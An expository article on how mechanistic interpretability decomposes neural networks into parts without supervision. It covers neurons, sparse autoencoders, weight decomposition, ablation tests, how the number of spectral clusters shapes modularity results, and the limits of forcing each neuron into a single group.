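# Granularity and disjoint grouping in the unsupervised decomposition of neural networks

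## What it means to split a network into parts

Unsupervised decomposition divides a trained neural network into parts without labels for what the parts should be. Training sets a network's millions or billions of numbers, and nobody plans what each one does, so researchers who want to know how the network works have to look for its organisation afterwards. Most of them work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations by which networks turn inputs into outputs. A supervised method starts with a concept, say the grammatical gender of a noun, and searches the network for something that matches it. An unsupervised method finds the parts first and names them afterwards, which helps if the network uses concepts that no human has thought of. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts the choice of decomposition among the field's core open problems.

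### Neurons, heads and layers as candidate parts

The smallest working unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in the numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the neurons before it, multiplies each by a weight, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function σ, for example one that replaces negative values with zero:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation, and the constant b is its bias. Weights and biases stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the activations of one layer form a vector with one coordinate per neuron. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). They alternate layers of this kind, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), with attention layers, whose attention heads move information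 from one token position to another.

These ready-made parts often do not have one job each. A neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical neuron that is sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A single role can also be spread over many neurons, none of which does the job alone. A common explanation for both is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer of n neurons holds far more than n concepts by giving each concept its own direction, that is, its own weighted combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are active on any one input. Attention heads have the same problem. When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the attention layers of a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*,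 the pieces they found typically spanned several heads. Whole layers, by contrast, are too coarse, because each holds so many features that locating a piece of information somewhere in a layer explains little.

The case against treating single neurons as the parts of a network has weakened during 2026. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, a pole being the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. One of their neurons adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, for a password-cracking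 tool and for the author of a Gospel. How many jobs a neuron has therefore depends on whether one looks at what makes it fire or at what it adds to the output, and, as Cammarata concedes, on what one counts as one thing.

Even if individual neurons were legible, someone would still have to decide which ones belong together, because models use many at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one language model, and its loss, the measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token. In the Gemma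 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times higher in the largest.

### The steps of a decomposition

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description of the components, and validation of the descriptions. Decomposition itself hides several decisions, which every unsupervised method makes in one way or another before anyone describes anything:

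1. Choose the elements. They may be neurons, attention heads, activation vectors recorded while the network processes a sample of text, or the weights.
2. Choose what makes a decomposition good. A clustering method needs a measure of similarity: two neurons might count as close if a large weight connects them, or if they fire on the same inputs. Other methods have a reconstruction goal instead, and look for parts whose sum comes near to the original activations or weights.
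3. Choose the form of the output, which settles whether an element may belong to several parts and whether parts may contain smaller parts.
4. Choose the granularity, that is, how fine the parts are. The setting may be the number of clusters k, a resolution parameter that makes groups larger or smaller, the size of a dictionary, or a penalty on using many parts at once.
5. Interpret the result. Researchers inspect the inputs on which a part is active and the effects it has later in the network, and give it a description.

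The early choices matter so much because there are too many possible answers to inspect. Ten neurons can be divided into separate groups in 115,975 ways, and a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets. The measure in step 2 and the restrictions in steps 3 and 4 narrow these to the few that researchers examine.

### Four forms of output

*On comparing clusterings* (Gates, Wood and colleagues, 2017) gives definitions that apply directly to networks. Let V = {v₁, …, v_N} be the set of elements. A clustering is a set of non-empty subsets C₁, …, Cₖ of V such that every element is in at least one of them.

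A hard partition adds the condition that no two groups share an element (Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j). Since the groups also cover V (C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ = V), every element belongs to exactly one group.

In an overlapping grouping, the groups still cover V, but an element may belong fully to more than one of them.

Soft membership replaces the subsets with a table of numbers. Element vᵢ belongs to group j to a degree uᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, and in the usual version each element's degrees add up to 1 (uᵢ₁ + … + uᵢₖ = 1). A row of (0.5, 0.5) may mean either that the element belongs to one group and the method cannot determine which, or that the element serves both. Because the row must add up to 1, it cannot record full membership of two groups.

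A tree is a collection of subsets of V that includes V itself and in which any two subsets are either nested or disjoint. It contains many levels of granularity, and cutting it at any level gives a hard partition. Gates and colleagues define hierarchical clusterings more broadly, to allow overlaps as well.

Suppose neurons v₁ and v₂ fire on French text, v₄ and v₅ on legal text, and v₃ on both. The overlapping grouping {v₁, v₂, v₃}, {v₃, v₄, v₅} describes this correctly. A hard partition into two groups has to put v₃ in one of them, which hides its other role. A hard partition into three groups can give v₃ its own group, which marks it as unusual but separates it from both sets of neurons it fires with. A tree that first divides French from legal has the same problem as the two-group partition, because it has to put v₃ on one branch.

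### Three families of method

The oldest of the three families groups neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a network as a graph in which the nodes are neurons and the strength of each edge is the absolute value of the connecting weight. It then applies spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to give each neuron k coordinates, and puts neurons with nearby coordinates into the same cluster. The aim is a low normalised cut, meaning that little of each cluster's connection weight leaves the cluster. The output is a hard partition, and k is set in advance, to 12 in the main experiments. Since the graph contains only weights, the method does not use information about which neurons are active on which inputs.

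Sparse dictionary methods start from a network's activations. Older techniques such as principal component analysis also look for directions in activation space, but they cannot find more directions than the layer has neurons, and superposition implies that there are more. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find more directions than neurons. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the formulation from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), with slightly simplified symbols, an encoder computes f = σ(Ex + b), a list of m non-negative numbers, and a decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = Df + c. Each of the m columns of D is a direction in activation space, called a feature or a latent, and f gives the strength of each feature on the input. Training minimises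 ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where the first term is the reconstruction error and S grows when many features are active. A larger λ makes the descriptions sparser but the reconstruction worse. Features can overlap, since several can be active on one input and a neuron can contribute to many of them. The researcher chooses the dictionary size m. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. In larger dictionaries, several narrow features often replace a broad one, which is known as feature splitting.

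An SAE only approximates what it describes. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Researchers also disagree about how much SAEs add. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

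The third family decomposes the weights themselves, because a network uses its weights to compute its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, which may have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. Each subcomponent has rank one, meaning that it measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u. Training favours having as few subcomponents as possible matter on any given input. It also requires the network's output to be preserved when the rest are switched off in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each weight is a sum of contributions from many subcomponents, so it does not belong to a single group. A mechanism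 may need several subcomponents in different matrices, and finding it means clustering them, which requires a second choice of granularity. Bushnaq and colleagues provide a clustering method but seldom used it, because most subcomponents made sense on their own.

### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

All three families produce candidate parts, and researchers test them by ablation: they switch off part of the network and see how its output changes. Zero ablation sets the chosen activations to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer to insert activations from a second, similar input. If the activations for "The Louvre is in" replace those for "The Colosseum is in", the landmark changes while the language and the kind of question stay the same, so any effect on the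 output concerns the landmark. Mueller and colleagues express the size of an effect as the difference

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right word, z is the part under test, z₁ is its natural value on input x, and z₂ is the value that the experimenter imposes.

Ablation can test whether a group of elements G is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour of the network. G is necessary if the behaviour disappears when only G is ablated, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when everything except G is ablated. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model chooses the first element of a sequence, tested sufficiency by setting every component outside the proposed group to zero.

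Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If either A or B is enough, each is sufficient (given the unit that combines them) but neither is necessary. Real networks contain arrangements of the second kind. Some attention heads do little until another head is ablated, then partly replace it; in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Ablation results can therefore depend on how the same network is divided into groups. If A and B can replace each other but are in separate groups, ablating one group at a time will suggest that neither matters, whereas if they are in the same group, that group is necessary.

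Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also identify groups of very different sizes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how four language models distinguish animate from inanimate things. Ablating the twenty most important connections reduced a score for the remaining behaviour to below 0.1 in every model, but the sets of connections that could sustain the behaviour alone were often large and spread out. Whether a mechanism appears compact or diffuse can therefore depend on which test a researcher uses.

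A group of weights can pass both tests, necessity and sufficiency, and still not be a good part. As *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out, the entire model is necessary and sufficient for everything it does. The group should therefore also be minimal, with nothing in it that the behaviour does not require. The paper reports a group of about 1.4 million weights, out of 805 million eligible ones in the language model Pythia 1B, that closely reproduced the predictions of a bigram model, which guesses the next token from the current one alone. It acknowledges that other weights in the network might do the same job.

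Ablation thus tests a group that someone has already chosen, and gives much less evidence about whether the network's structure justifies that choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons, SAE features, circuits and whole populations of neurons as compatible descriptions at different scales. If so, when a method fixes the number of parts, several numbers might be right for different purposes, and some might be right for none. If the method also forbids overlap, a neuron with two roles can be grouped under only one of them. The example of the French and legal neurons suggests that the effects of these two constraints are connected, since adding a third group there partly made up for the lack of overlap.

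## How the number of clusters changes what is found

Spectral clustering shows the effect of granularity clearly because the researcher sets the number of clusters, k, and can score the result. The main evidence comes from studies of small image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, in which whether a network counted as modular depended partly on k.

### How spectral clustering divides a network

The procedure that Filan and colleagues used has five steps:

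1. Build the graph, with neurons as nodes (including the inputs and outputs) and absolute weights Aᵢⱼ as edges. A strong negative weight therefore counts as much as a strong positive one, and biases play no part.
2. Add up the edge strengths at each neuron to get its degree, dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D that is zero everywhere else.
3. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A). If each neuron has a number, multiplying the list of numbers by L gives the difference between each neuron's number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
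4. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that L only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor. If it is small, strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
5. Treat each neuron's k numbers as coordinates and run k-means on the resulting points. This algorithm places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

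If a network consisted of k disconnected pieces, all the neurons in a piece would map to the same point, and k-means could separate the pieces easily. Trained networks are rarely like that, so their points spread out into less distinct groups. Since k sets both the number of coordinates and the number of centres, going from four clusters to five can change every group instead of just splitting one of them.

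The normalised cut measures how good the partition is:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the degrees of its neurons, so each term is the share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves it. Finding the partition with the lowest score is NP-hard, so an exact answer is impractical for large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier, approximate version of the problem, and Filan and colleagues use the score of the partition it returns as the network's score.

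### Why scores at different k are not comparable

Suppose that k clusters have equal volume and that the connections ignore the boundaries between them. A share 1/k of each cluster's weight then stays inside and (k − 1)/k leaves, so the score is

k × (k − 1)/k = k − 1.

In a graph with no structure, a cluster with a share sᵢ of the total volume contributes 1 − sᵢ to the score. The shares add up to 1, so the score is k − 1 even if the clusters have unequal volumes. Such a graph would score 3 at k = 4 and 11 at k = 12, so a score of 2 is unremarkable with four clusters but far below what an unstructured graph would score with twelve.

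Dividing the n-cut by k makes it easier to interpret. Filan and colleagues show that n-cut/k is the probability of leaving a randomly picked cluster by following one of its connections, chosen in proportion to weight. But this probability also rises with k in an unstructured graph, from 1/2 at k = 2 to 11/12 at k = 12.

Networks with random initial weights do not score exactly k − 1 either. The main experiments used multi-layer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which before training scored between 2.3 and 2.45 at k = 4 and between 10.2 and 10.4 at k = 12. About 60 per cent of the weight left a cluster at k = 4 and about 86 per cent at k = 12, although only the number of clusters had changed.

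These scores probably fall below k − 1 because the network has layers. It has five weight matrices. If all five carried the same total weight, cutting through the middle one would divide the network into an early and a late half, and only a fifth of each half's weight would cross the boundary. The score would be 0.4, far below the 1 that even mixing gives at k = 2. This cut is available in any network with this architecture, whatever it has learned.

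Even the formula varies between papers. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) puts a factor of 1/2 in front of the sum, which halves every score. Comparisons therefore need the same formula, the same k and a baseline with the same architecture.

### Trained networks against their own shuffles

The baseline in these studies is the trained network with the entries of each layer's weight matrix randomly shuffled. The researchers clustered and scored these shuffled networks too. Shuffling preserves how many weights are zero and how large the others are, but destroys the arrangement that training produced. If the trained network scores lower than all its shuffled versions, that arrangement must account for some of the clustering.

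The first version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used k = 4 and 320 shuffles per network. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10, reduced to greyscale). After ordinary training, they were pruned until 90 per cent of their weights were zero, because pressure to save connections may produce modularity in biological networks. Among networks trained without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, all ten Fashion-MNIST networks scored lower than every one of their shuffles, as did seven of the ten MNIST networks but only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Five CIFAR-10 networks scored higher than all their shuffles, which means they were less clusterable than chance.

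The 2021 version used k = 12 and 50 shuffles, with five networks per setting. All the pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks scored better than their shuffles, with or without dropout. The table gives the average scores after pruning.

| Training data | Dropout | k = 4, trained | k = 4, shuffled | k = 12, trained | k = 12, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
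| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 8.69 | 9.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 8.11 | 9.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | – | – |

The differences between trained and shuffled networks are consistent but small. Without dropout, the trained MNIST networks scored about 2 per cent lower than the shuffled ones at k = 4 and 3 per cent lower at k = 12. With dropout, they scored about 10 per cent lower at both values of k. Most of the drop from the initial scores therefore came from sparsity and the distribution of weights, which the shuffled networks share. Even after training, half of the weight in a typical MNIST cluster was on connections to neurons outside it at k = 4, and about three quarters was at k = 12. The 2020 paper describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

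The result also depended on the kind of network and its training. Filan and colleagues tested small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image, and found that no pruned network beat all its shuffles. A larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10 reliably beat all its shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. Six published networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, all scored below the average of their shuffles, but sometimes only slightly. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185.

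### The result at k = 2

Both the 2020 and 2021 versions have an appendix that repeats the test with other numbers of clusters (k), but only the 2020 appendix includes CIFAR-10. The next table shows how many networks out of ten scored lower than all 320 of their shuffles. The reported accuracies are the same at every k, which suggests that each run clustered the same networks.

| Training data | Dropout | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
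|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

With two clusters, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network passed. Without dropout, nine CIFAR-10 networks passed at k = 2, but only one did at k = 4. The results at k = 2 alone would suggest that networks trained on photographs are modular and those trained on digits are not, while the results at k = 4 support the opposite conclusion.

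The cut between early and late layers may explain part of this. At k = 2, both trained and shuffled networks scored about 0.3, close to the 0.4 of the simplified calculation above. If the best way to make two groups is to separate early layers from late ones, the score mostly measures how much weight each layer has, which shuffling within layers doesn't change. A larger k also requires separating neurons at the same depth, where the arrangement of the weights matters more.

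Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any k that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons. The evidence from k = 4 to k = 12 fits this for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but for CIFAR-10 without dropout, the claim that the network is modular fails in most of that range. Such a claim therefore needs to state the range of k it covers. Passing at several values of k also doesn't show that the groups agree, because the test compares only scores. A network could pass at both k = 4 and k = 10 even if the ten groups cut across the four.

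### Clusters in networks that learned noise

Clusterability might be a side effect of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. To check, the researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks' accuracy stayed at the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Before pruning, these networks scored about the same for clusterability as untrained networks. After pruning, they scored about the same as their shuffles (2.09 against 2.08 at k = 4, without dropout), and no network beat all of its shuffles.

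Training for 1,000 passes through the random data instead of 20 gave a less clear result at k = 4, where one of ten networks without dropout and three of ten with dropout beat all their shuffles. At k = 12, none did. The k = 4 and k = 12 analyses used different numbers of shuffles, so k may not be the only reason for the difference.

The researchers then reduced the dataset to 3,000 random images, few enough for a network to memorise. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised every label and were more clusterable than their shuffled versions at both k = 4 and k = 12. Clusterability therefore seems to come with learning, not with gradient descent alone.

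At k = 4, the networks that had memorised noise had an average score of 1.88, the same as those that had learned to recognise clothing. Random pixels contain no edges, shapes or categories of object for separate groups of neurons to specialise in, so a low score alone cannot show that the clusters correspond to sub-tasks a person could understand.

A stricter shuffle rearranges only the non-zero weights, so the pattern of surviving connections stays fixed. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that training made some representative networks more clusterable than this pattern alone would predict. In the full data in its appendix, nine of ten MNIST networks with dropout were more clusterable than all their stricter shuffles, but none of the ten Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout were, although all ten had passed the ordinary test. In those ten networks, the choice of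 which connections to keep could account for much of the clustering.

### Near-zero scores from tiny groups

The normalised cut adds up the share of each cluster's connection weight that goes to other clusters, so a cluster of three neurons counts as much as a cluster of three hundred. A small group of neurons with almost no connections to the rest of the network adds almost nothing to the score. If a network has eleven such groups, spectral clustering at k = 12 can give each its own cluster, put everything else in the twelfth and get a score near zero.

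Filan and colleagues sometimes saw near-zero scores in networks trained with L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the weights. They judged that these scores did not reflect the structure of most of the network, and retrained until the score was clearly above zero. This was reasonable, but it means the published L2 results come from a selected set of runs. It also means the researchers had an idea of a good partition that their score did not capture.

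L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, produced the reverse pattern. Pruned MNIST networks scored 10.06 at k = 12, while shuffled versions of them averaged 2.72. L1 tends to leave many weights at or near zero, so shuffling the few large ones may detach small groups that training had kept connected. If so, the shuffled networks scored low for the same uninteresting reason as the discarded L2 networks, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether the trained networks have parts.

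### Whether the clusters do anything

Other experiments give better evidence that clusters can reflect function. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to give their sum modulo 10, a task that suits processing each half separately. At k = 12, the pruned networks scored 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. The gap was much smaller (8.92 against 9.04) when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. Hod and colleagues visualised clusters of first-layer neurons in networks trained on the two-digit sum, and almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image.

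Hod and colleagues also tested clusters by ablation, using k = 16 for small and medium networks and k = 32 for ImageNet networks. They divided each cluster by layer, switched off the resulting groups one at a time, and compared each loss of accuracy with the losses from switching off 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Highly important groups were more common than expected by chance, but the typical group was often no more important than a random one.

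They repeated the test at k = 8, 12 and 16 on a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network and describe the results as generally consistent. The size of the effect did change, most clearly when they clustered the whole network by its weights, one of the four clustering methods they tried. With that method, the average cluster scored 0.91 at k = 8, 0.74 at k = 12 and 0.68 at k = 16, where 1 means as important as random groups. When they clustered each layer separately by correlations between activations, the score fell less, from 1.05 to 0.96. Scores for the other two methods did not fall steadily, and the margins of error are wide. In the ImageNet network VGG-16, by contrast, the average cluster scored above 1 with all four methods.

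The choice of k also affects which parts can count as important. For its ablations, the 2020 paper used ten clusters instead of four to get finer groups. It counted a group as important only if the group made up at least 5 per cent of its layer, ablating it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and the loss was greater than from ablating any of 100 random groups of the same size. Many of the groups were too small to qualify. A larger k makes more groups fail the size rule, even in the same network.

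Later work separates structural evidence from functional evidence more firmly. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity, meaning dense connections within groups and sparse ones between them, from functional modularity. It trains reinforcement learning networks to be modular by penalising long connections, then works out what the resulting modules do. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that only intervention can establish that two functions rely on separable machinery. By that standard, a low normalised cut is a reason to run an ablation but does not itself show that the functions are separable.

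### Clustering by gradients

Spectral clustering can also group a network's behaviors instead of its neurons. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used it to test a theory of why language models improve smoothly as they grow. They suppose that models learn discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and learn the most frequently used ones first. A model that has learned the first n quanta still lacks those of higher rank. If the quantum of rank r is useful with frequency proportional to r^−(α+1), adding up the frequencies of the missing quanta gives a remaining loss proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters.

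Michaud and colleagues measured α ≈ 0.083 from the losses of six Pythia language models, excluding a seventh that did not fit the trend. From this value, the theory predicts that the frequencies of the quanta fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot.

To look for the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. For each token they computed the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. They reasoned that if the model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the two gradients should point in similar directions. They computed the similarity of every pair of gradients and applied spectral clustering to the resulting matrix, which treats it as a graph whose nodes are predictions and whose edges are similarities between gradients.

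For the examples they present, Michaud and colleagues asked for 400 clusters, many of which made sense when they read them. Most clusters involved predicting the same token each time, usually in similar contexts, but one contained different numbers that each continued a numbered sequence. These examples are evidence that gradients contain information about how a model makes a prediction. They don't show how many skills the model has, because the researchers chose the number of clusters.

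### Why the power law in cluster sizes is weak evidence

Michaud and colleagues then ranked the clusters by size. Since they had no reason to prefer one k, they plotted size against rank for many values of k and measured the slope of the envelope, the line that bounds all the curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000 the slope was about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The two values agree within their estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2.

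Agreement means little unless the sizes of the clusters follow the sizes of the skills, and the number of clusters, k, directly affects cluster size. With 10,000 tokens and 400 clusters, the average cluster must contain 25 tokens. If the tokens involve more than 400 skills, some clusters have to combine several. If they involve fewer, the algorithm has to split some skills to produce 400 clusters. The normalised cut also favours clusters of similar volume, which may lead the algorithm to break up common skills and merge rare ones. Michaud and colleagues also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier sequence, because these were common and clustered badly, so the sample does not have the natural frequencies that the theory describes.

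They tested their method on a problem with a known answer. They trained a small network on 500 artificial subtasks. In each, the network had to say whether a certain set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a slope of −1.4, but clustering the network's gradients gave about −1.1. This error of 0.3 is larger than the gap between −1.24 and −1.08 in the language model, even though every input in this test belonged to exactly one subtask. If the method made the language model's slope too shallow by the same amount, the true slope would be about −1.5, which is no longer close to −1.08.

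In a second test, without a neural network, Michaud and colleagues simulated up to 1,000 subtasks. They gave each subtask a random centre in a space of d dimensions, scattered artificial gradients around it with adjustable noise, and ran spectral clustering with k = 100, 200 and 500. With 1,000 dimensions and heavy noise, the curves resembled those from the language model, including a sag in the middle and a sharp drop at the end. The slope of a single curve depended on k and on which part they measured. The envelope of the curves was more stable, and its slope followed the true slope with an error of about 0.2.

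This simulation justifies using the envelope instead of a single k. It does not test whether the skills follow a power law, because every simulated dataset was generated from a power law. A stronger test would simulate subtasks whose sizes are equal or fall off exponentially, and check whether the algorithm still produces a curve like the language model's. Without such a test, the measured slope cannot distinguish the theory from alternatives in which the algorithm partly determines the sizes.

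The theory also has support that does not depend on k. In the artificial task, where the subtasks are known in advance, networks learned individual subtasks abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues that found a similar pattern in language models, with breakthroughs in the loss on particular groups of examples that were not visible in the average.

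Later researchers have kept the idea of discrete skills more readily than the method for finding them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) shares the premise, but finds that the original model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a new scaling law from the quanta, and assumes without measurement that their frequencies follow a power law. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) is the most critical of the clusters, and says the results of such discovery methods often fail to match interpretable skills. It also objects that the theory treats skills as independent, when some may build on others.

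Whatever the value of k, the clustering puts each token in a single group, as if the model used only one quantum to predict it. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they followed individual tokens across models of increasing size, the loss on most of them improved at several sizes rather than just one. On their theory, this means most predictions draw on several quanta.

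## Forcing each neuron into one group

Spectral clustering puts every neuron in exactly one group. The argument that this misdescribes a network has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some neurons take part in several mechanisms.
2. A hard partition puts each neuron in one group.
3. Some of the groups in a hard partition therefore lack members or mix functions.

The premise about partitions is true by definition, so the dispute is about whether mechanisms share neurons, and how often. If they do, the conclusion follows. As with the French and legal neurons, assigning a shared neuron to one group leaves at least one mechanism incomplete, unless that group contains both mechanisms and so mixes their functions.

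A partition can still represent overlapping mechanisms if a mechanism may consist of several groups. If two neurons share a group only when they belong to exactly the same mechanisms, every mechanism is a union of whole groups. But the partition does not record which groups to combine, so someone has to work that out separately. It can also need up to 2ᵐ − 1 groups for m mechanisms, one for each combination of mechanisms a neuron can belong to, so ten mechanisms could need 1,023 groups.

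### An example with six neurons

Suppose neurons 1 to 4 fire together on 100 prompts and neurons 3 to 6 fire together on another 100. Two neurons share an edge if they fire on the same prompt, and the edge's weight is the number of prompts on which both fire. The edge between neurons 3 and 4 has weight 200, ten other pairs have edges of weight 100, and the remaining four pairs have no edge. Neurons 3 and 4 each have degree 600, and the others each have degree 300.

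For the partition {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, edges with a total weight of 400 cross the boundary. The normalised cut, which adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves it, is

400/1800 + 400/600 ≈ 0.889.

The example is symmetrical, so {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} get the same score. The table compares these two with the even split and with the best partition into three.

| k | Partition | Normalised cut |
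|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | 0.889 |
| 2 | {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, 6} | 0.889 |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 1.000 |
| 3 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 2.000 |

With two clusters, the result depends on how the algorithm breaks the tie. With three, the shared pair, neurons 3 and 4, becomes its own module, although these neurons never fire without either 1 and 2 or 5 and 6. No partition contains both true groups, whatever the number of clusters.

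This problem does not show up in the scores. If all fifteen pairs of neurons were connected equally strongly, the best scores would be 1.2 at k = 2 and 2.4 at k = 3. The example has better scores at both values of k, so comparing it with an unstructured graph would correctly indicate structure, even though no partition represents that structure accurately.

Spectral clustering computes the missing information and then discards it. The eigenvector that separates the two sides gives neurons 1 and 2 one value, neurons 5 and 6 the opposite value, and neurons 3 and 4 exactly zero. This places the shared neurons halfway between the others, but k-means then assigns them to one side.

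Ablation would not necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose each behaviour needs all four of its neurons, and a researcher tests the groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Switching off the larger group disrupts both behaviours, while switching off the smaller one disrupts only the second. The researcher could naturally conclude that the larger group is a general-purpose module and the smaller one a specialist that depends on it. Testing {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} instead would suggest that {3, 4, 5, 6} is the general-purpose module and {1, 2} the specialist.

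### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far of disjoint groups in a language model, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched the open model Llama-3.1-8B for groups of MLP neurons that it uses together on many prompts. Half of their ten million prompts came from educational web pages, and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. They added about 500,000 prompts aimed at particular behaviours, such as grammar and code.

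The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each neuron influences the model's most likely next token, ŷ. The score is |h × ∂log p(ŷ)/∂h|, the neuron's activation h multiplied by the sensitivity of the prediction to it. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers (there are 32).
2. Build a graph that connects neurons which often appear in these lists on the same prompts. Frequently used neurons would coincide often by chance, so the weight of an edge is a z-score, which measures how far the number of shared prompts exceeds what the two neurons' separate frequencies predict.
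3. Divide the graph with the Leiden algorithm, a community detection method that does not need the number of groups in advance. A resolution parameter γ controls their size, with larger values giving smaller groups.
4. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than 20 per cent of prompts, and discard groups with more than 128 members.

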